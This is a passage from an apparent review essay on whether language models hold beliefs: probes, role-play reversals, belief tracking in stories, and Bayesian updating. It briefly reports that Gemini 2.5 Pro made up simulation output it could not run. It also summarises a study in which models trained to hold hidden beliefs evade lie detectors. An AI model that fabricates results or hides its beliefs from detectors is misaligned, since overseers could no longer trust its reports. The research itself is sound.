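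In the first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse all its answers. Two examples followed; in one, the model stated that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on generic facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

This doesn't show that the model lost track of the facts, because the probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) argues that if the true answer and the expected answer always coincide in a probe's training data, the labels cannot determine which of them the probe detects. In his experiments, probes trained on cases where the two differed could still recover the truth from models that were answering falsely.

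Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained their probe on data that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, so that its direction had to mark the facts whether or not the model was reversing its answers. They used the retrained probe for the main experiments.

They replayed two scripts to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation, meaning the positions of the factual and non-factual answers had reversed. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell, from 99% to 95% on generic facts, from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra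 questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret because people disagree about the factual answers to questions about machine consciousness.

Gemma hadn't written either script, but a live conversation with it about consciousness produced a similar reversal. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and hardly present in the 4-billion version, so using a larger model doesn't obviously fix the problem. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search did even worse, often falling below chance after a long conversation, even on generic facts.

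Steering was also unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations, at the token just before the answer, that pushed the model towards answering "yes" to the chakra questions when there was no prior conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering in the same direction pushed it towards "no". On the consciousness questions, the effect was much the same before and after. A developer who tests a steering vector on short prompts therefore can't assume it will have the same effect in a long conversation.

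The study covers only a few conversations. It also measures the truth direction after the answer appears in the text, so it doesn't show that the direction affected which answer Gemma gave. The steering experiments don't show this either, because they intervened at a different position in the text.

### Playing a role or changing one's mind

People change their minds in conversations too, and if a model had been persuaded, we would expect its truth signal and its answers to change together. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe was trained at the first turn of a dialogue and then frozen. Its output moved with the answer that the model Qwen2.5-7B kept later, which could mean the model was revising a belief.

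Lampinen and colleagues think their own results fit role-play better, and their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, in which one says that it is conscious and the other denies it. Gemma's representations swung back and forth as the turns alternated. People can argue both sides of a debate without changing their beliefs each time they switch, so the swings suggest role-play rather than changes of belief. Stories had much less effect. Gemma's representations barely moved after it had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. The effect seems to depend on whether the model itself had been speaking as someone who held the view. In a further test, they added an exchange to the chakra script in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises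 its earlier replies. The margin recovered substantially but stayed negative.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found signs that playing a role does little to change what a model believes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested claims that were respectable at the time, for example that light travels through an invisible aether. With a suitable prompt, the model stayed in character every time they asked who it was, but the readings from its truth probes changed little. Training it on 300 in-character answers moved these claims only 5% of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. The shift was larger in models with "emergent misalignment", which become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In those models, claims that deny or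 praise historical atrocities moved 28% of the way.

The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why only one found a reversal. One possible reason is that a prompt telling the model to be Darwin is an open pretence, like a story. Another is that this prompt doesn't mention the aether, whereas the chakra script had the model assert the claims that the questions were about.

The signals can still be called beliefs if they are attributed to the persona, one of the candidates on Wilder's list. The flipped signals would then be real beliefs, but they would belong to a persona that exists for only a few turns, so they would not be stable. These objections apply less to Smolin and Wilder's behavioural test because it doesn't use probes, but it didn't include hours of conversation either.

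In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and tested four lie detectors on the models. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse than it had on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

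### Measuring stability instead of assuming it

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask whether a model's beliefs in general are stable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure stability one belief at a time. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a real belief should survive the supposition of anything else that you haven't ruled out. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, having learned the third category from made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They count a statement as believed if the probe sorts it as true. The set *X* contains everything the model doesn't disbelieve, meaning all the "true" and "neither" statements. The stability of a belief *P* is

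γ(*P*) = (number of *x* in *X*, other than *P*, for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of *x* in *X* other than *P*)

The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. Pr(*P* | *x*) is estimated by running the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" through the model and applying a second probe.

Suppose *X* has five members. The model believes that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway and Tromsø is in Norway, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70, so *t* is 0.70. It is undecided about two others: that Oslo is in Sweden and that Norminsk is in Jamoates. With invented numbers for the conditional probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

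| Belief | Given Paris in France | Given Oslo in Norway | Given Tromsø in Norway | Given Oslo in Sweden | Given Norminsk in Jamoates | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Tromsø is in Norway | 0.69 | 0.80 | – | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The model is equally confident about Paris and Oslo, but the Oslo belief is more fragile because the model never ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Dropping the belief on the supposition that Oslo is in Sweden is reasonable in itself. The Tromsø row shows how crude the count is, since a fall to 0.69 counts as much as a fall to 0.20, and any fall takes the belief that sets the threshold below it. The average for this toy model is 0.67.

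Dies and colleagues computed the same average for 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The median across models was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what drugs treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The scores depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated, and a second method pushed them towards 1. The rankings are more informative than the scores. Probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability, and the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models.

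They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer changed from round to round. This probability changed more on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

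This is the best reply so far to the claim that all truth signals are unstable. Some are more stable than others, and a measurement of the activations modestly predicts which ones will persist under pressure. But γ relies on probes to identify what the model believes, so Levinstein and Herrmann's objection applies to it too. High stability isn't always good either, because a false belief that resists all evidence would score very well.

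γ also doesn't explain what happened to Gemma. The challenges in this experiment contained no arguments, lasted three turns and never asked the model to play a role. Gemma's beliefs about sound and space may have stayed the same during the chakra conversation because they were more stable than its beliefs about chakras, or because the conversation never raised them. Researchers could find out by measuring γ for both sets of beliefs, then replaying a script in which the model argues against both.

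## How does a model track beliefs while it reads?

A probe doesn't reveal how a model arrived at a belief. If we know the mechanism, meaning which activations hold each piece of information and how the model combines them, we can predict what the model will answer after we alter one piece. Nobody would expect some of these answers from the text, so a wrong account of the mechanism is unlikely to predict them by luck.

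Researchers have looked for two kinds of mechanism for tracking in-context beliefs. One tracks what each character in a story believes. The other keeps probabilities over things the text never states, such as the hidden process that is producing the text.

### Noor and the oat milk

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. They call the ability to infer what others believe and want "theory of mind". In a story from BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind tests for language models, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

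In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B. Many heads encoded what was actually in the pitcher, but only a group in the middle layers also encoded what Noor believed, with probe accuracies above 80%.

Mistral itself got 33% of the false-belief questions right, although each had only two possible answers. When Zhu and colleagues steered it along a direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false", its score on these questions rose to 66%, but its score on stories where Noor sees the swap fell from 95% to 85%. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. So the activations influenced the answer, but the experiment doesn't explain how a model gets from "Noor does not see" to "oat milk".

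### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps for simpler stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

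The model first gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the residual stream that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. The ID depends on order of appearance, not the word itself, so if the story began with Carla, she would be the first character.

The model then uses these IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It makes two copies of a piece of information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token, next to some content that may be needed later (the payload). The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the model can use it to find the matching address and retrieve the payload.

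Attention does the matching. An attention head turns the vector at the later token into a query *q* and the vector at each earlier token into a key *k*. It then gives each earlier token a weight proportional to

exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the key. If the pointer matches the address, *q* · *k* is large, most of the weight goes to that token, and the head copies its payload forward.

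The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Bob's bottle. While reading the story, it stores an address and a payload at the token "beer". The address is the IDs for "first character" and "first object", and the payload is the ID for "first drink". It does the same at "coffee" with the second character, object and drink. Because the question mentions Bob and the bottle, pointers for the first character and first object reach the final token, the colon after "Answer". These pointers match the address at "beer", so the *binding lookback* retrieves the ID for "first drink".

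The final token now holds only an ID for the drink's position in the list, "first drink". In the *answer lookback*, the model uses this ID as a pointer. It matches the same ID at the token "beer", and this time the payload is the word itself. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointers are for the first character and the second object. Neither drink has that combination as its address, so the model has nothing to retrieve.

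This indirect method is useful when a model reads the story before the question. The model can leave labelled information in place and retrieve what the question requires, instead of working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

### Testing each step

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by running the model on pairs of related stories and copying activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Each test used 80 pairs.

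To test the answer lookback, the experimenters used two stories. The correct answer in the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and objects and introduced new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. The experimenters copied the vector at the final colon from the other story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word by then. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. This makes sense only if the vector copied at those layers meant "the first drink".

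To test the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the two sentences of the story, so that beer came second but still belonged to Bob. They then replaced the vector for "beer" in the original story with the one from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same and only the IDs changed. Making this swap between layers 33 and 38 switched the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

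The experimenters also swapped the IDs at the characters and objects, where the IDs originate. The answer stayed the same, as it should if the address and the pointer are both copies of these IDs, because the swap would then change both and they would still match. When they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointers changed, the answer switched to the other drink.

A third lookback handles what the characters can see. Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. The model creates another ID at the sentence about who can see whom, leaves an address there and sends a pointer to the question. To test this *visibility lookback*, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where they couldn't, and checked whether "unknown" changed to the name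 of a drink:

| Where they copied activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither copy worked alone, because each changed only the address or the pointer, so the two no longer matched. The evidence suggests that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched, though this is less certain. That ID would let the model find Carla's drink when the question is about Bob.

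### Belief and reality share a slot

In the first story, Bob is ignorant about the cup but not wrong about anything. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies texts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." According to the paper, the model uses a shared slot for both values and separates belief from reality through routing, rather than storing "blue" as a belief and "red" as a fact in separate places.

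They looked for a small set of directions that control the answer, meaning that copying the activations along them from another run changes the answer to that run's colour. Directions found using only questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of the full effect in three models from different families. The researchers call this shared space a value slot. It holds a colour but does not determine whether the colour counts as a belief or a fact.

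Whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with the facts is determined at the end of the question, by a second set of directions that the researchers call a router. To find it, they took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, such as green. They copied part of these activations into the end of the neutral question "The cup is", which the model usually completes with "red". The answer changed to "blue", Anna's belief, in every case. If the copied part had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". A separate router for reality made the model treat questions about Anna's belief as questions about the facts. Neither router could reproduce more than 28% of the other's effect.

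The model also relies on these routers during normal reading, when nothing is copied. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect.

The lookback can also store its result in the value slot. A text may say only that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue and missed a later repainting, so the model has to infer her belief. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter the character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. The inferred colour goes to roughly the same slot as a stated one, since directions found with one kind of belief controlled the other with 74% to 97% of the full effect in models without chat training.

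In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe distinguished colour words in the sentence about belief from those in the sentence about reality with perfect accuracy. But the part of the vector that controls the answer doesn't use this information, so the probe alone would have been misleading.

Routing could also help explain role-play. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fictional and counterfactual statements. If Gemma handles a persona the same way, it could have kept the facts about chakras available while it answered in character. This is speculative, because Steele and colleagues used texts of a few sentences and Gemma's conversation was much longer.

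It is less clear whether any of this is the model's own belief. The closest candidate is the models' tendency to default to reality. All of them completed the neutral question with the real colour in at least 75% of cases. But "reality" here means whatever the text presents as real, and the model has no independent evidence about the cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief.

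### What happens when the wording changes

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the earlier probing experiments on 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models, again with stories from BigToM. Larger models and those with chat training represented characters' beliefs better. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the real probes didn't succeed only because they had thousands of adjustable numbers.

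They then changed the prompts by adding ten random tokens, adding an irrelevant statement from another story, specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, or stating what the character believed at the start. None of these changes affects what Noor ends up believing, and the last two should make the task easier. Yet even changes that kept the meaning the same could lower the probes' accuracy on characters' beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models represent the actual situation fairly stably, but that their representations of other people's beliefs vary with the prompt.

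The lookback experiments suggest one reason. When Llama-3-70B read stories from BigToM, Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same sequence of steps at similar layers, but the model stored the information along different directions from those it used for Bob and Carla. A probe trained on one kind of story could therefore fail on another even if the model tracked the belief correctly. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, these representations do well on use but badly on uniformity. The belief router generalized better to sentences in which Steele and colleagues replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced", but this is a small change, and they tried it in only one model.

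A wrong answer about a belief can also come from a mistake about the world. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) gave models a reliable record of what had happened in each story, and far fewer errors could then be attributed to reasoning about beliefs. *OmniToM* (2026) suggests that models may recognise what a character could see but still struggle to infer what the character believes. Different models may well fail at different steps. To find out, experimenters could use lookbacks, inserting the correct activations at each step and checking which insertion corrects the answer.

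### Probabilities over hidden states

Everything the model tracked about Bob was all or nothing. But a reader should often be unsure, and a good predictor then needs credences, or degrees of belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce a visible token at each move.

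One of their examples has three states and repeats a simple cycle: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who knows these rules but starts in the middle has to work out the current state from the digits. The observer's belief state is a list of three credences, one for each state. After a token *x*, the new belief state is

*η*′ = *η T*⁽*ˣ*⁾ / (sum of the entries of *η T*⁽*ˣ*⁾)

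Here *η* is the old list, and the entry in row *i*, column *j* of the table *T*⁽*ˣ*⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, produces *x* and moves to state *j*. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step for the change of state.

Suppose the observer starts with a credence of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1:

| State before the token | Credence | Probability of producing 1 | Product | Next state |
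|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to produce 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | About to produce 1 |
| About to produce 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | About to produce a random digit |
| About to produce a random digit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | About to produce 0 |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives a credence of 2/3 that the next digit is random and 1/3 that it must be a 0. The observer has ruled out the remaining state, in which the next digit must be a 1.

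The belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. An observer who starts afresh and sees 0 and then 1 can be certain that the next digit is random. One who sees 1 and then 0 should consider a definite 0 and a definite 1 equally likely. In both cases, the next digit has a 1/2 chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A network that stored only its prediction for the next digit couldn't distinguish the two cases, so its later predictions would be worse.

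### Where the credences appear

Three credences that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from this process without giving it the rules. They then used linear regression to predict the correct credences from the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer, and the predictions reproduced the fractal.

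A regression can sometimes create the pattern it is meant to detect, so they ran several checks. A map fitted on 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence, the fractal collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone didn't produce it.

In another process, two random digits come first and a third digit indicates whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. The regression failed on every single layer, including the last, but succeeded when the researchers combined all the layers. This fits the theory, because the last layer only has to predict the next digit, so distinctions that matter only for later digits can remain in earlier layers. Distances between the network's representations closely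 matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* reports that a single linear map with a constant term can recover the correct predictive state from transformers and from three kinds of recurrent network. The result therefore doesn't favour either side in the dispute over recurrence.

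Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they found the belief states but not a circuit that updates them. They didn't alter a belief state to see whether the predictions changed, so their evidence is correlational, though unusually detailed. The processes they studied had only three to five states and two or three tokens. The belief states needed for natural language would have more dimensions than a residual stream, so a language model could keep only a compressed version.

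### Curved beliefs in a language model

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on artificial text. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

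The researchers then switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to the new value. The spread of the predictions widened at first, as if the model had become less sure what it was reading, and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. This experiment doesn't show whether models generally update by the right amount.

The model's activations for different means lie along a curve. Probes could identify the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. However, a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate as the numbers moved further from that range. No single direction represented "higher mean" along the whole curve.

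Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, which is a problem when the activations for different beliefs lie on a curve. Suppose an experimenter wants the model to believe that the mean is 500. Straight-line steering takes the average activations for 300 and 700 and moves halfway from one to the other, but the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve is usually not on the curve. In Llama, this moved the mean to 500 but also made the spread of the predictions much too wide. Steering along the curve mostly preserved the spread.

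Truth directions may have the same problem. A direction that works on one set of statements could be a nearly straight part of a curved shape, which would help explain why some directions don't transfer to other sets. However, Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this on truth. Their steering experiment also used the last layer, where activations are only one step from the output, so we would expect the two to have similar shapes.

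### Stories and a planted variable

Ordinary stories are more realistic, but nobody can calculate the correct credences for them. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, paused a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures further down and eventually rescues them. The happiness rating dropped at the fall, the sadness rating rose when the creatures appeared, and both trends reversed at the end.

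Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded before the model had seen any question. Emotions that were close together in the ratings also tended to be close together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of pairwise distances. Steering towards happiness changed the ratings through the rest of the story, so the activations had some causal effect.

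These ratings are less clearly beliefs. A score of 7 for sadness could mean that the model is fairly confident the story is sad, or that it is certain the story is moderately sad. Only in the first case is the score a credence. Bigelow and colleagues treat the ratings as estimates of belief, but they have no correct answer to compare them with, so they can't show that the model is tracking probabilities.

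Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, produced readable text for which the correct credences are known. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The direction was the hidden state. The eight states formed a ring, and at each token the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Because Jerpelea controlled the steering, he could calculate the credences of an ideal observer who knew the rules and the writing model's exact probabilities.

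He then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text alone. A linear map from its activations explained about half of the variation in the ideal observer's credences (R² = 0.49). The map picked out the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

Most of that success didn't require knowing how the hidden state moves. Jerpelea trained a second transformer on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, and it did nearly as well on the original documents (R² = 0.41). The first transformer's advantage disappeared on the opening stretch of each document, before the first change of state. We should expect this if the advantage came from having learned the ring, because there is no previous state to reason from at that point.

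Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each state over these opening stretches and tested all 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring against these averages. The true order fitted best for the first transformer but ranked somewhere in the middle for the second. This is strong evidence that the first transformer had learned which states follow which. But he never altered its activations, so we don't know whether it used the belief state to choose its next word.

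### How far this goes beyond toy texts

The lookback account has the best causal evidence, and it answers one of the objections to language-model beliefs, that the model just produces the drink that sounds most likely after "Bob". At least in these stories, the model stores who did what and retrieves it when the question arrives, and it gives predictably wrong answers when experimenters alter the intermediate steps. This is a clear example for a representationalist who wants a state that carries information and that the system uses, though the state mostly represents Bob's belief and not the model's.

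Prakash and colleagues confirmed the main steps in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but they chose models that could already do the task. Gemma 3 27B got 53% of the questions right when the characters couldn't see each other and 39% when the story specified who could see whom. With three characters and three objects, even the three chosen models couldn't reliably answer questions about who had seen what. The prompt also helped by telling the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the experiments show how a model applies this rule but not whether it would come up with the rule by itself.

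Steele and colleagues located the routers in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using short sentences built from a few templates. Larger commercial models such as GPT-4o solved the study's basic task without error, but their weights are private, so nobody outside the companies can check whether they use the same mechanism. The evidence for credences is more scattered, coming from small networks trained on artificial sequences, a one-billion-parameter model reading lists of numbers, and a 110-million-parameter model trained on steered text.

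No experiment has yet connected the two mechanisms. A lookback retrieves one definite answer, whereas a belief state assigns probabilities to several. If Bob was in the room when Carla filled the cup, but was probably looking at his phone, a careful reader would think he probably doesn't know about the coffee. A model would have to carry a probability through the visibility lookback to represent that, and the stories tested so far specify only whether a character can see.

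## Do models revise their beliefs as the evidence requires?

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a hotel in the north of a city, then changes the request to the south, and the assistant still books one in the north. The assistant may have failed to register the change, registered it but not used it when booking, or searched in the south for a while before going back to the north. These are failures to update correctly, to act on a correct update and to keep it, and they need different remedies even though they lead to the same booking.

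Most tests of rational updating are designed to detect wrong updates, because outside artificial problems nobody knows exactly what credence a model should have in an outcome such as a Democratic victory in 2028. But researchers can check whether a model's credences are consistent with each other, whether they drift in a predictable direction, and whether the model gives up a conclusion when the support for it is removed.

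### Coherence and Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. On the usual assumption, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.10 to get $1 back. If its credences added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could profit by buying both tickets from the agent instead. A Dutch book is possible exactly when credences break a basic law of probability.

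Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts. They adapted questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

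Asked each question in a separate chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules. It gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat 55%. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, and the chance of a death toll in "four figures" at 10%. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation.

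When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in the same chat, Gemini broke a rule of probability in only 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. They conclude that these models can apply these rules but have no set of credences that persists across chats. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding from branching conversations that beliefs are partly specific to the conversation.

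Some of the violations in separate chats may be noise, because the study counts a gap of one percentage point as a violation just like a gap of 20, and the models pick their answers partly at random. Some of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The same-chat result may make the models look more consistent than they are. Once "50%" appears in the chat, a model can get the probability of the opposite event by subtraction, whether or not it has a settled view of the election.

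### Does the new credence follow from the old one?

A model can hold coherent beliefs at every moment and still update them badly. One way to check is to ask it for its prior credence, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and its credence after seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first two answers determine what the third should be. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison over four hypotheses and found that models do not consistently update as the rule requires. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models making judgements about men and women generally reported lower final credences than their earlier answers implied. Their errors were much closer to zero than those of human participants, who erred downwards for men and upwards for women.

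These tests rely on the model's own reading of the evidence. Filbry and colleagues also set problems with a known correct answer, in which a model had to identify an invented protein from measurements. In one example, four proteins were equally likely before the measurement, which was −1.47. That value had a probability density of about 0.354 if the protein was "Xylocorein", 0.012 if it was "Nebulase", and almost zero for the other two. The correct credence in Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.64 when it had to reply immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first.

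The researchers measured the size of such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *p*(*h*) ln[*p*(*h*) / *q*(*h*)]

where *p* is the correct credence in hypothesis *h*, *q* is the model's, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. A perfect answer scores zero, and Gemma's immediate answer scores about 0.32. The measure is hardest on a model that rules out a hypothesis too early, because later evidence can't revive a credence of zero under Bayes' rule.

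When models chose a series of measurements themselves and replied without reasoning, all five models tested ended with at least 30 percentage points less credence in the right answer than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own measurements. With reasoning switched on, Gemma matched the ideal Bayesian on these problems.

A harder version had no exact solution that a model could work out by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to run a simulation, but it had no means of running one, so it made up the output. It gave 85% credence to a protein when the correct figure was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave zero credence to two proteins whose correct credences were 16% and 26%. Once it could write and run code, all four of its credences were within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct ones.

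So current models can apply Bayes' rule when they have room to calculate. But these prompts included every probability the model needed. A doctor or a detective first has to judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports each hypothesis, and correct arithmetic won't fix a bad judgement.

### The martingale property

If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today. More precisely, your present credence should equal the average of your possible future credences, weighted by how likely you think each one is. This is called the martingale property.

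The museum example from earlier shows why it follows from Bayes' rule. You are 80% confident that the museum is open. The probability of dark windows is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, and seeing them would lower your credence to 0.36. The probability of lit windows is 0.78, and seeing them would raise it to 0.92. Your average credence after looking is therefore 0.22 × 0.36 + 0.78 × 0.92 ≈ 0.80, the same as before. You will probably become a little more confident, but the smaller chance of a larger fall balances this exactly.

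He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They recorded a model's credence before and after a step of reasoning on many questions and fitted the line

change in credence = *M* × (earlier credence) + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, because the earlier credence shouldn't predict the change. A positive score means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If *M* is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.8 will on average gain 0.06 relative to one that starts at 0.2.

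They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the credence expressed in each step of the reasoning. When the models reasoned in writing, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning.

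Prompts that encouraged critical thinking barely helped. Across all the experiments, the average score was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no special prompt. Debate, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides, did better on forecasts, with 12 of the 18 scores negative and none clearly different from zero. Forecasts also tended to be less accurate when scores were higher, though the study did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

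One weakness of the test is that it measures expressed confidence. An author who opens an essay cautiously and ends with a verdict will look entrenched even if their credence never changed. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are less likely to explain apparent entrenchment, because a first rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the score down. He et al. also studied only how models respond to their own reasoning, not to new outside evidence.

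### Answering the same question again and again

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. They read the probability of each option directly from the model's output rather than relying on its expressed confidence. The model's own answers add no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should stay the same. But they drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

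Kim and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, which they call answer seeding, they collected a few answers from separate runs and put them in the prompt, so that the model started with a sample of its own opinions. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. For an earlier position *j* and a later position *k* in the series of answers, training minimises

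−Σ *p*ₖ(*a*) ln *p*ⱼ(*a*)

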